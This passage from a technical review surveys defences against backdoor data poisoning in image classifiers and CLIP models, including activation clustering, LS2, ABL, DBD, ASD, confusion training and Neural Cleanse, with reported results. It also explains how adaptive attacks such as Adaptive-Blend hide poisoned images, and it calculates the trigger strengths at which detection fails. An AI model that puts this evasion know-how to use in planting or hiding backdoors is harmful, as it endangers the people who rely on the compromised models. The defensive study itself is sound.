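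In *LS2*, Peng, Yang and colleagues got rather different results for some of these procedures. They also tested the ordinary blend on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, but used a larger network, PreActResNet-18. SPECTRE again did well, reducing the attack's success rate to 7.1%. SCAn, which had failed completely in the earlier test, reduced it to 2.5%. Spectral Signatures left it at 80.2%, worse than in the earlier test. The network may explain the difference, since the procedures examine its activations. SCAn did much worse on 100 classes of ImageNet with another network, VGG-19, where the ordinary blend still succeeded 85.6% of the time.

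SPECTRE also failed in these tests, leaving the ordinary blend at 88.6% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar size with 100 classes. Each class has only 500 clean training images, and Peng and colleagues used 500 poisoned ones, so about half of the target class was poisoned. That much poison undermines SPECTRE's estimate of clean variation, which relies on most images being clean. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because SPECTRE stopped two other attacks that used just as many poisoned images.

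These experiments all used digital patterns on objects or traffic signs, so they don't establish how well the procedures would work when the trigger is a pair of glasses worn in front of a camera.

### Adaptive-Blend, an attack that hides the second group

Qi and colleagues designed attacks to evade these procedures, still assuming that the attacker can change only the training data. Adaptive-Blend, their version of the blended trigger, makes the pattern a less reliable sign of the target class during training, so the model has to use it together with the picture's ordinary content. The silhouette score fell from 0.26 to 0.11.

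| Procedure | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% | 76.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 1.2% | 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 0.5% | 69.0% |

SPECTRE found about ten of the 150 poisoned images, compared with about 145 before. It still removed its quota of images, but nearly all of them were clean. Peng and colleagues confirmed the result on their larger network, where SPECTRE removed 2.6% of the poisoned images and the attack's success rate fell only from 71.9% to 71.2%.

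Concealment makes the attack less effective. Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time without any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blend. Concealment also works only when there are few poisoned images. As their number approached 1,000 on CIFAR-10, the procedures began to find them again, because so many examples of one pattern produce a strong response in the model whatever the attacker does. This limit doesn't help a defender much, since the attacker chooses the number and 150 was enough.

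The limit of 1,000 poisoned images does not hold in general. On the ImageNet classes, poisoning 1% of the data with Adaptive-Blend meant about 1,300 poisoned images, yet SPECTRE removed only 44% of them and the attack's success rate stayed at 74.8%. At 5% poisoning, SPECTRE removed 95.6% and the success rate fell to 4.2%. The results also depend on the network. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, SPECTRE alone cut Adaptive-Blend's success rate from 70.0% to 21.3%.

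The attack also leaves some difference between the activations of poisoned and clean images. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, and the groups still lay at noticeably different distances from it. A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, but later methods try to recover this remaining evidence.

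### Training the model so that the groups separate again

Peng and colleagues change how the first model is trained but leave the detection procedures unchanged. They start from label smoothing, a common technique that makes a model less confident. Ordinary training sets the target probability to 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. With K classes and a smoothing rate s, the targets become 1 − s + s/K for the given label and s/K for each other label. With ten classes and s = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01.

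For an image x with label y, smoothing adds one term to the ordinary loss:

(s/K) Σₖ (w_y − w_k) · f(x)

To make this term smaller, training pushes the activations of every image labelled y in the same direction, by an amount proportional to s, and the class becomes more compact. But if s is the same for all images, poisoned and clean images move together and the distance between them hardly changes. If poisoned images had a smoothing rate s_p and clean images s_c, the pushes on the two groups would differ by (s_p − s_c)/K times a fixed vector, and the groups would move apart.

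The defender can't set different rates for poisoned and clean images without knowing which are which. The LS2 method uses each image's learning speed as a substitute:

1. Train for ten passes through the data with s = 0.1 everywhere.
2. In each pass, record every image's margin, which is the score for its given label minus the highest score for any other label. Average the margins over the passes.
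3. Give each image its own smoothing rate between 0 and 0.2. The image with the lowest average margin gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 0.2.
4. Finish training with these rates, then run one of the existing procedures on the activations.

The method works as long as the model learns poisoned images at a different speed from clean ones, whether faster or slower. In these experiments, images with altered labels had lower margins, including those from the ordinary blend and Adaptive-Blend. Wu and colleagues usually saw the opposite with whole-image patterns, but models learn poisoned images more slowly when there are fewer of them, and these experiments used only 150.

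The table below gives results for Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images removed, then the attack's success rate after retraining.

| Procedure | Ordinary training | Uniform smoothing | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0%, 71.5% | 3.3%, 70.7% | 0%, 71.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.7%, 71.8% | 33.3%, 52.5% | 72.7%, 2.7% |
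| SCAn | 11.3%, 70.2% | 13.3%, 69.6% | 72.7%, 5.1% |
| SPECTRE | 2.6%, 71.2% | 66.7%, 13.7% | 82.0%, 2.4% |

SPECTRE with LS2 still left about 27 poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. Activation Clustering didn't improve, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to k-means, which struggles to isolate such a small group. Clean accuracy fell from 93.8% without a defence to 88.6% with SPECTRE and LS2. SPECTRE with ordinary training reached 90.3%, so LS2 accounts for a little under two points of the drop.

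They also tested LS2 against an informed attacker. They designed a correct-label attack, with a wave pattern across the image, to blur the groups and make poisoned images about as easy to learn as clean ones. In its strongest versions, with 150 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 78.2% of the time without a defence, and SPECTRE with LS2 reduced this to 2.4% or less. The attacker did better against the defence only with weaker versions of the attack, two of which had their success rates cut from 41.7% to 12.5% and from 29.1% to 13.5%.

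This is useful evidence, but the attack wasn't very demanding. SPECTRE with ordinary training stopped the strong versions equally well, so they hardly tested what LS2 adds. Uniform smoothing made the defence worse, raising the success rate of one strong version from zero to 70.9%. A defender who simply turns on label smoothing could lose existing protection.

### Looking at several layers

The procedures described so far use activations from a single layer. An attack that hides a trigger in the last hidden layer may still leave traces in earlier layers, where the network has processed the pattern but not yet determined the class.

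*FLARE* (2024) describes a method that combines measurements from all the hidden layers. A hidden layer in an image network consists of many channels, each of which responds to one learned feature. FLARE takes a measure of abnormality from each channel and then proceeds as follows:

1. Combine an image's measurements into one long list and compress it with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
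2. Group the whole dataset by density, without dividing it by label. The algorithm gradually demands that points lie closer together and records when each group appears and when it breaks up.
3. If the clean images do not hold together as one group, drop the last layer's measurements and try again, continuing backwards through the network until they do.
4. Split the dataset into two groups and treat the more stable one as poisoned. A group's stability is the difference between the density at which it breaks up and the density at which it appears.

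Poisoned images share a trigger, so their activations should form a tight group that stays together as the maximum distance allowed between neighbours shrinks. Clean images vary more, so their groups should break up sooner.

FLARE found all the poisoned images in an ordinary blended attack on CIFAR-10 and wrongly removed only 0.02% of the clean ones. It also coped with a blended attack that had no single target class: triggered images from each class received the label of another, so there was poison under every label. FLARE found 99.6% of it, and Activation Clustering found none. (The paper's figures for Activation Clustering need some care. For the single-target blend, it reports that the procedure found no poison and also that success after retraining was 0%, which is hard to reconcile.)

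The poisoning rate in these tests was 10%, or 5,000 images, over thirty times as many as Qi and colleagues used. *FLARE* reports no result for Adaptive-Blend. Its test of an adaptive attack used the patch counterpart, Adaptive-Patch, again at 10%, and found 92.1% of the poisoned images with 1.05% false alarms. Adaptive-Patch is best concealed at much lower poisoning rates. Even so, about 395 poisoned images would remain, and Qi and colleagues had planted the Adaptive-Patch backdoor with 150, at 97.5% success. Adaptive-Patch was designed against the older procedures, so it is not known how well FLARE would withstand an attack aimed at its own use of several layers.

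Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report results for Adaptive-Blend in *TED-LaST*. Their method measures how close an image is to its predicted class at each layer of the network. The defender first passes a set of trusted clean images through the model. For each new image, the method ranks these reference images from nearest to farthest at each layer and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A rank of 1 means that the nearest reference image belongs to that class.

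A genuine photograph of the finance director might have ranks of 12, 5, 1 and 1 over four layers. A photograph of a stranger with the trigger might have 240, 180, 60 and 1, because the network at first represents the picture as somebody else. Adding up the changes between layers gives 11 for the genuine photograph and 239 for the stranger's. Mo and colleagues found that triggered images had larger totals than clean images of the target class, even under Adaptive-Blend.

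TED, the predecessor of TED-LaST, compared an image's ranks with those of clean images from all classes together. This made the range of normal behaviour so wide that adaptive attacks could fit inside it. TED-LaST builds one detector for each predicted class and gives more weight to layers in which images of that class are well separated from those of other classes.

On CIFAR-10 with the Adaptive-Blend attack, 94.0% of the images that TED-LaST flagged were triggered. Its F1 score, which combines this precision with the share of triggered images caught, was 93.7%, compared with 69.4% for TED. SCAn caught no triggered images. On traffic signs, TED-LaST scored 96.7%, only slightly above the older TED's 95.4%.

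These figures aren't directly comparable with SPECTRE's because Mo and colleagues screened individual test images after training instead of cleaning a dataset and retraining. Half of their 2,000 test images carried the trigger, which raises the precision. The two scores correspond to TED-LaST catching about 934 of the 1,000 triggered images and wrongly flagging about 60 of the 1,000 clean ones. If only one image in 10,000 carried the trigger, those rates would mean roughly 640 false alarms for each triggered image caught.

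TED-LaST also needs 200 trusted images per class, five times the forty photographs the lock company took of each employee. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes another layer-by-layer method, intended for defenders with few clean examples.

Mo and colleagues tested TED-LaST on stronger attacks, which they built by combining several known, general methods of evading detectors. In some of these attacks, the same trigger led to different target classes depending on the original image. TED-LaST's lowest F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 85.6%. These attacks are a harder test than Adaptive-Blend alone, but none was designed to keep an image's ranks steady from layer to layer, as an attacker who knew about TED-LaST would presumably try to do.

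### Judging the whole model from its activations

Latent separability can also help test a finished model without its training data. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that judges the model as a whole and needs neither clean nor triggered images. For each label, the method searches in two ways for activations that would make the model choose that label. One search is meant to reproduce the activations of a normal model, and the other to exaggerate whatever is abnormal in a backdoored one.

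BARBIE then calculates a relative competition score, which measures how strongly one label's activations dominate the model's output, and checks whether the results look like those of clean models. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because adaptive attacks can easily defeat methods based on distances or clusters. A backdoor must dominate the output to work, so dominance should be harder to hide.

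BARBIE almost never detected a recent attack that leaves poisoned images correctly labelled. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 models backdoored by this attack and 200 clean ones. Over five runs, BARBIE caught 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the clean ones. The target class had an average score of about 0.51, well within the normal range. It never became dominant enough to stand out, probably because the attack used few poisoned images and kept their labels correct. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) proposes an addition to detectors that examine trained models. The addition steers their search away from a class's ordinary features, which can easily hide a weak trigger.

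## Training on suspect data without learning the backdoor

Most defences that search a model's activations first let the model learn the backdoor. A defender who controls training can intervene earlier by changing how the model learns. Most methods of this kind rely on the observation that a trigger is usually easier to learn than the real task.

### Networks often learn poisoned images first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. During training, the average loss always fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, including a blended one, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned images to work.

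The order can reverse when there is little poisoned data, as it did in Peng and colleagues' tests with 150 images, so early loss is a better clue when there is a lot.

Deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few passes is not enough to prevent a backdoor. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but some have a high loss and are not deleted, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 images to succeed. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by then the network has learned many clean images too. In a test with BadNets, Li and colleagues trained normally for 20 passes and took the 1% of images with the lowest loss, of which only 26% were poisoned.

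### Anti-Backdoor Learning: isolate, then unlearn

Li and colleagues' method, ABL, widens the gap between the two groups and then uses the suspects to remove the backdoor:

1. For the first 20 passes, replace each image's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
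3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 passes to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, minimise the average loss on the remaining images minus the average loss on the isolated ones. The minus sign makes the model worse at giving the isolated images their labels, which is called unlearning by gradient ascent.

A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of about 61%. Step 1 keeps the loss on clean images near that level, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that many end up well below 0.5. In the BadNets test, this raised the share of isolated images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

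Step 4 is needed because most of the poisoned images are still in the training data. With 5,000 poisoned images and 500 isolated ones, at least 4,500 remain. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated images and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Unlearning cut this to 3%. All the poisoned images share one trigger and one target class, so breaking the link between the two for a few images weakens it for the rest.

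Blended triggers were harder to remove than BadNets triggers. At 10% poisoning, a blended noise pattern still succeeded 16.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, 24.6% on traffic signs and 21.4% on a 12-class portion of ImageNet, compared with 3% or less for BadNets. Li and colleagues suspect that a pattern mixed into the background resembles something clean pictures can contain, which makes it harder to isolate and unlearn. With 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the blended trigger's success rate from 99.5% to 8.6%, and clean accuracy was 84.4%, about a percentage point higher than without it.

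Gao, Bai and colleagues later tested ABL on faces, using 9,000 training photographs of 30 people from the VGGFace2 dataset. They blended noise into 5% of the images at α = 0.1. The attack still succeeded 96.7% of the time after ABL, even though their appendix gives the best result from six settings of γ. A defender who did not know the trigger could not choose the setting this way.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes another defence that relies on the trigger being easy to learn. The defender adds a side branch to the network as a decoy for the backdoor and trains the main branch to differ from it. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate quickly fell to 0% in the main branch but stayed at 100% in the decoy. The two branches had to differ in both features and predictions. When only the features differed, the main branch's classifier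 could still adapt to the backdoor, and the defence failed in every case.

### Decoupled training: learning the pictures before the labels

A backdoor links a pattern to a label, so a network that never sees the labels can't learn that link. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) builds a defence, DBD, on this idea:

1. Remove all the labels and train the network's feature layers by self-supervised learning. The network sees heavily altered copies of each picture, for instance cropped or recoloured, and learns to give copies of the same picture similar features.
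2. Freeze those layers and train a simple classifier on top of them, using all the labels.
3. Keep the labels of images with a low loss and discard the rest. Train the whole network on both sets by semi-supervised learning, in which the model's own predictions stand in for the missing labels.

The alterations in step 1 also damage the trigger. In the door-lock example, a poisoned photograph of a stranger should get features similar to those of other people who look like the stranger, so the label "finance director" fits badly and produces a high loss. ABL treats a low loss as suspicious, but DBD treats a high loss as suspicious because its model has not yet learned the trigger when DBD measures the loss.

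Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, tested DBD against blended triggers at α = 0.1 and 5% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time and clean accuracy was 91.7%. DBD did equally well on the face photographs, but the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on traffic signs and 100% of the time on a 30-class portion of ImageNet. They attribute these failures to step 2, which trains the classifier on every label, including the poisoned ones. If the features still carry some trace of the trigger, the classifier can connect it to the target class.

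DBD is also slow. It took almost 13 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with less than an hour for ABL. On the ImageNet images, it took 62 hours.

### Adaptive splitting: deciding again which labels to trust

Gao and colleagues' own method, ASD, never trains the main model on all the labels. It divides the data into a clean pool, whose labels the model may use, and a polluted pool, whose labels it ignores. The loss is

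L = Σ L_s(x, y), over the clean pool, + λ Σ L_u(x), over the polluted pool

where L_s is a loss computed with labels, L_u is a loss computed without them, and λ sets the balance. The defender updates the pools after every pass:

1. Start with ten trusted images per class in the clean pool. For 60 passes, add the images with the lowest loss in each class, slowly at first so that few poisoned images get in.
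2. For the next 30 passes, fill the clean pool with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss, regardless of class.
3. For the last 30 passes, make a temporary copy of the model before each split and train the copy on all the labels for one pass. Fill the clean pool with the half of the images whose loss fell least, then discard the copy.

The last stage deals with difficult clean images. A photograph of an employee in a hat and poor light may have a loss as high as a poisoned image, so the first two stages would leave it in the polluted pool. Suppose its loss falls only from 6 to 5.5 in the copy, while a poisoned image's loss falls from 8 to 0.2 because the trigger is easy to learn. The last stage separates the two images by how much their losses fall. Without this stage, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 80%.

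At 5% poisoning and α = 0.1, ASD cut the blended attack's success rate to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and to 0.6% or less on traffic signs, ImageNet and faces. At 1% poisoning, the lowest rate tested, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 3.9% and clean accuracy was 93.8%. Training took under three hours, much less than DBD took.

The trusted images have to be almost entirely clean. With three poisoned images among the 100 starting images, the blended attack succeeded 0.8% of the time, but with four it succeeded 99.9% of the time. BadNets still failed with four. A defender who has no trusted CIFAR-10 images can start from 100 clean ImageNet pictures instead, which limited the blended attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.6%.

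A trigger that the network learned slowly would cause trouble in the last stage, because the poisoned images would look like hard clean ones. Gao and colleagues tried to create such a trigger by optimising a faint whole-image pattern on a separate clean model. It succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% with ASD. They think the pattern's properties probably did not carry over from the clean model to the one under attack. If so, the trigger may still have been easy to learn, and the test is weak evidence of how ASD handles triggers that are learned slowly. They did not include Adaptive-Blend in their comparison.

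### Confusion training: making the real task impossible

ABL depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the ordinary task, but a defender can also make the ordinary task harder to learn. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) does this with confusion training, which needs a small trusted clean set.

In the lock example, the company would take trusted photographs of its staff and repeatedly relabel them with random wrong names during training. This stops the model from learning which face goes with which name. It can still learn to link the trigger pattern with the finance director, because none of the trusted photographs contains that pattern. If the model still assigns a training photograph the name on its label, that is probably because the photograph contains the pattern.

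The procedure is:

1. Train a model normally on the suspect dataset.
2. Continue for 6,000 small updates. Each update uses a batch from the suspect dataset with its given labels and a batch of trusted images with random wrong labels. The combined loss is [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(trusted batch)] / λ. With λ = 20, the wrongly labelled batch gets 95% of the weight.
3. Rank the whole suspect dataset by loss and keep the half with the lowest loss. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on those images, then on the best fifth, and so on down to the best hundredth, for six rounds in all.
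4. Find the classes whose activations look like two groups, and remove the images in those classes that the final model still classifies according to their labels.
5. Train a new model on the rest.

The wrong labels change at every update, so the model can't memorise them. Repeated selection concentrates the poison. If 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are poisoned and every round keeps them all, they make up 0.3% of the data in the first round and 30% in the last.

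### A test with 150 poisoned images

Qi and colleagues compared their method with ABL and DBD on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 network and 150 poisoned images, a much lower poisoning rate than in most of the ABL and ASD tests. The table shows results for the ordinary blended trigger and for Adaptive-Blend, whose pattern is harder to learn.

| Defence | Ordinary blend: attack success | Ordinary blend: clean accuracy | Adaptive-Blend: attack success | Adaptive-Blend: clean accuracy |
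|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 93.6% | 84.8% | 94.0% |
| ABL | 6.9% | 90.5% | 95.1% | 85.7% |
| DBD | 4.4% | 92.0% | 2.4% | 92.7% |
| Confusion training | 1.6% | 93.1% | 2.2% | 92.8% |

All three defences worked against the ordinary blend, but ABL made Adaptive-Blend more successful. The network no longer learned the poisoned images first, so the 50 images that ABL isolated were presumably mostly clean. Unlearning them would damage the model without weakening the backdoor, much as ABL can harm a model trained only on clean data.

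DBD relies on poisoned images having labels that contradict their content, so it can work even when the trigger is hard to learn. This explains why it stopped Adaptive-Blend. In a correct-label attack, where the labels match the images, it reduced the attack success rate only from 99.8% to 89.8%.

Confusion training found all the poisoned images in the ordinary blend attack and 96.2% of those in Adaptive-Blend, while wrongly removing 1.6% and 3.5% of the clean images, respectively. The choice of network may partly explain these results, since SPECTRE, which had failed against Adaptive-Blend on the smaller ResNet-20, found 90.2% of the same kind of poison on the larger network used here. On traffic signs, however, SPECTRE found none of the Adaptive-Blend images, while confusion training found 98.3% and cut the attack's success rate from 93.9% to 0.3%.

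The method also worked on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.3 million images. It found every blended image at 1% poisoning, and the attack never succeeded after retraining. Qi and colleagues tried poisoning rates down to 0.1%, or 50 images on CIFAR-10. For those tests, they report only detection rates, which stayed near 100% for most attacks but dipped for Adaptive-Blend. They do not state the blend ratio for any of these tests.

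The main CIFAR-10 tests used 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, the method still found all the images with the ordinary blended trigger, but it also discarded 19.3% of the clean images, and clean accuracy fell to 91.9%. It often failed with the VGG16 and DenseNet-121 networks, which Qi and colleagues think are too hard to train this way. A defender can avoid this problem by cleaning the data with one network and training another on the result. Cleaning CIFAR-10 took 150 minutes, about twice as long as Spectral Signatures.

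An attack could still evade confusion training if the model couldn't learn the trigger without also learning the ordinary task. Qi and colleagues tested an attack whose trigger moved each image to the class after its true one, so the model had to recognise both the object and the trigger. At 1% poisoning, confusion training's detection rate fell to 86.6%, but the attack succeeded only 5.7% of the time after retraining. They caution that stronger attacks of this kind may be possible.

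### A variance-based defence for blended triggers

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, try to recover the trigger itself and then remove every image that contains it. Their method needs no trusted clean set. It assumes that the pattern is small, simple and always in the same place:

1. Train a very small network, with one or two convolutional layers, on the suspect dataset. It should be able to learn the trigger but not the real task. For each class, take the 20 correctly classified images with the highest scores as suspects.
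2. Compute how strongly each pixel affects the score, using the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes). Find the most influential pixel for the suspects. If its influence is distributed differently in low-scoring images of the same class, treat the class as possibly poisoned.
3. Make a map of the influential pixels and keep those whose values vary little among the suspects. The average colours at these positions form the candidate trigger.
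4. Paste the candidate onto images of other classes. Keep it only if the small network then assigns enough of them to the suspect class.
5. Train a detector on gradient maps of images with and without the candidate, at random opacities from 0.1 to 1. Run it on the whole dataset.
6. Remove the images it flags and train a clean model.

Aseervatham and colleagues run steps 1 to 4 with three small networks, in case one of them is too simple to learn the trigger or complex enough to learn the real task as well.

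Step 3 looks for low variance because the pattern is the same in every poisoned image. Since x' = αk + (1 − α)x and k is constant at each pixel,

var(x') = (1 − α)² var(x)

At α = 0.5, the variance falls to 25% of its normal value, which is easy to see. At α = 0.1 it falls only to 81%, and at α = 0.02 to 96%. If a pixel's values follow a bell curve, the random error in its variance estimate with just 20 suspects is typically about a third of the true value, which would hide either of these smaller changes. Detection presumably relies mostly on the gradient map when the pattern is faint.

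For a pattern that covers the whole image evenly, the variance does not help at any opacity. It falls by the same factor at every pixel, and the method cancels that factor when it rescales the variance map to run from 0 to 1.

The experiments used six triggers: four 3×3-pixel squares or grids, a 10×14 cartoon, and a cartoon that spanned the image. Aseervatham and colleagues compared their method with SCAn, ABL and AGPD, another detector of poisoned training images. SCAn and AGPD each received ten trusted images per class. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the six triggers, with one target class and 10% poisoning. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 images.

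| Dataset | α | Variance-based | SCAn | ABL | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 93.3% | 92.8% | 68.6% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 76.6% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.1 | 83.1% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.2 | 93.6% | 84.6% | 87.0% | 72.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5 | 98.1% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 79.5% |

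The variance-based method and SCAn performed nearly equally on CIFAR-10, but the variance-based method did clearly better on Tiny ImageNet. It did much worse when every class was a target. In that test, at α = 0.1, it scored 56.2% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny ImageNet, while AGPD scored 70.7% and 20.8%, and SCAn scored zero on both.

These averages are weak evidence of how well the method handles faint patterns over a whole image, because five of the six triggers were small. At α = 0.1, the CIFAR-10 average of 93.3% would be possible even if the large cartoon had scored only 60%, and the Tiny ImageNet average would be possible even if it had scored zero. Aseervatham and colleagues give separate scores for the large cartoon only at full opacity, where the method scored above 99.8% on both datasets. The task is far easier at that opacity because the poisoned images look much more alike. The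 trigger they use to illustrate the method is a half-transparent 3×3 white square (α = 0.5).

They also did not report attack success or clean accuracy after retraining, or test any poisoning rate below 10%. At that rate, a method with a high F1 score can still miss many poisoned images. If its errors were split evenly between missed poison and false alarms, an F1 score of 93.3% on CIFAR-10 would mean that about 330 of the 5,000 poisoned images remained, over twice as many as Qi and colleagues used to plant a blended backdoor.

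The first step would probably fail if the trigger were not easier to learn than the task. The small network would then give its highest scores to easy clean images, and the later steps would search those images for a pattern they don't contain.

### Models trained on images and captions

CLIP-type models have no fixed list of classes. They learn to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), and classify a picture by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a dog". An attacker adds a trigger to some pictures and pairs them with captions that describe the target. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) explains that training then moves the embedding of any picture with the trigger closer to those of the captions, and lists blended textures among the possible triggers. A poisoning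 rate of 0.01% is enough, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which cites work that began with patch triggers. Poisoned pairs tend to have unusually similar embeddings, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), so the ease of learning the trigger can again help to reveal them. *Neural Antidote* (2025) describes two defences that weaken the link between trigger and caption. RoCLIP matches pictures with the most similar captions from a large pool, so a poisoned picture is not necessarily trained with the attacker's caption. CleanCLIP adds a self-supervised loss for pictures and text separately and fine-tunes the model on clean pairs, so the defender needs a trusted set of captioned pictures.

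## Testing whether a finished model contains a backdoor

A buyer who receives only a finished model can still feed it any input and, with access to the weights, calculate how each pixel affects the output. Most tests use this access for trigger inversion, a search for an input change that makes the model assign every image to one class. Such a change exists for any class of any model, so the tester also has to judge whether the change is suspicious.

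### Neural Cleanse: looking for an unusually small change

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed judging the change by its size. Turning any face into the finance director's normally means altering much of the picture. If the model has a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger. They describe a change as

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

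where the mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and the pattern Δ holds the new colours. At m = 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and at m = 0 the pixel stays as it was. The test needs a set of clean images and works as follows:

1. Pick a class t. Search for the m and Δ that minimise L(x', t) + λ|m| over the clean images. L is the usual loss for the label t, and |m| is the mask size, the sum of all the mask's values. Adjust λ during the search so that the model assigns more than 99% of the altered images to t.
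2. Repeat for every class.
3. Find the median mask size, then the median distance of the sizes from it (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). A class's anomaly index is its own distance from the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve.
4. Flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

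Suppose a ten-class model has a mask size of 9 for one class and 150, 160, 170 and so on up to 230 for the others. The median is 185 and the MAD is 25, so the small mask has an index of 176 / 37.1, or 4.7. The next smallest, 150, has an index of 0.9.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four with white squares covering about 1% of the image and two with triggers covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. But on a backdoored face model with 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 people the attacker had not targeted. Checking all 1,283 took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a faster version that dropped unpromising classes early.

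The search often found a smaller trigger than the attacker's. For a 16-pixel trigger on traffic signs, it found one with a mask size of 14.7, but for a 576-pixel trigger on the PubFig celebrity faces, the mask size was 171.

### The mask size of a blended trigger

A pattern blended into the whole image fits the same formula, with m = α at every pixel. On a 32×32 image, a 3×3 opaque patch has a mask size of 9, while a full-image blend at α = 0.2 has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. In the ten-class example, 205 would be above the median, so the test would not flag the model. At α = 0.1, the mask size would be 102 and the index 2.2, just high enough for the test to flag the model.

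Experiments with larger opaque squares suggest how big a trigger can be before detection fails. On traffic signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues could no longer detect the backdoor once the square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits. It was higher, at 39%, for the 1,283-person face model, because clean classes tend to need larger masks when a model has more classes. The mask size of a full-image blend, as a share of the image, is α. If size were all that mattered, a blend at α = 0.2 would just escape detection on traffic signs but not on faces. Opaque sunglasses covering a fifth of the image would have the same mask size.

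The mask size of 205 is an upper bound, because the search can find a smaller change that works. At α = 0.2, a pattern value of 200 turns a pixel value of 100 into 120. A pattern value of 255 does the same with a mask value of 0.13, which would reduce the mask size to about 132. The model may also respond to a weaker version of the pattern than the attacker uses. Wu and colleagues found that blended triggers could begin to work at a strength of about 0.05, which corresponds to a mask size of 51.

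A very faint pattern can therefore be easy to find. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, tests a chessboard pattern that covers the whole image but changes pixel values by only 3 out of 255. Neural Cleanse detected it in all 50 trials on CIFAR-10 when the trigger worked on every class. By the same arithmetic, a mask size of about 20 would be enough to reproduce this pattern. Neural Cleanse has more difficulty with a model that responds only to a fairly strong blend.

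The search can also fail for reasons unrelated to trigger size. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that it can settle on a poor solution and miss even the patches it was designed to find. The search can also find a "trigger" for a class nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looked like an aeroplane, and adding it to an image made the model label the image "airplane". Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes an attack on pretrained image encoders.

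### Searching for other kinds of change

According to Abbasi and colleagues, trigger-inversion tools work well against patches that are the same in every image but struggle when the trigger varies with the image. A photo filter causes similar trouble because it changes each pixel's colour by an amount that depends on the original colour. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) pointed out that earlier methods could not detect such triggers because they looked for a fixed pattern of limited size in the pixels.

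Their method, FeatureRE, looks for regularity in the activations instead. The trigger adds much the same component to every image's activations, so the activations of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice of the activation space in which some combination of activations is fixed and the rest can vary. FeatureRE searches for an image transformation that makes the model predict the target class and puts the activations on such a slice. It detected 93% of cases correctly in its original tests, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors.

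A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalised the Neural Cleanse formula:

φ(x') = (1 − m)φ(x) + mΔ

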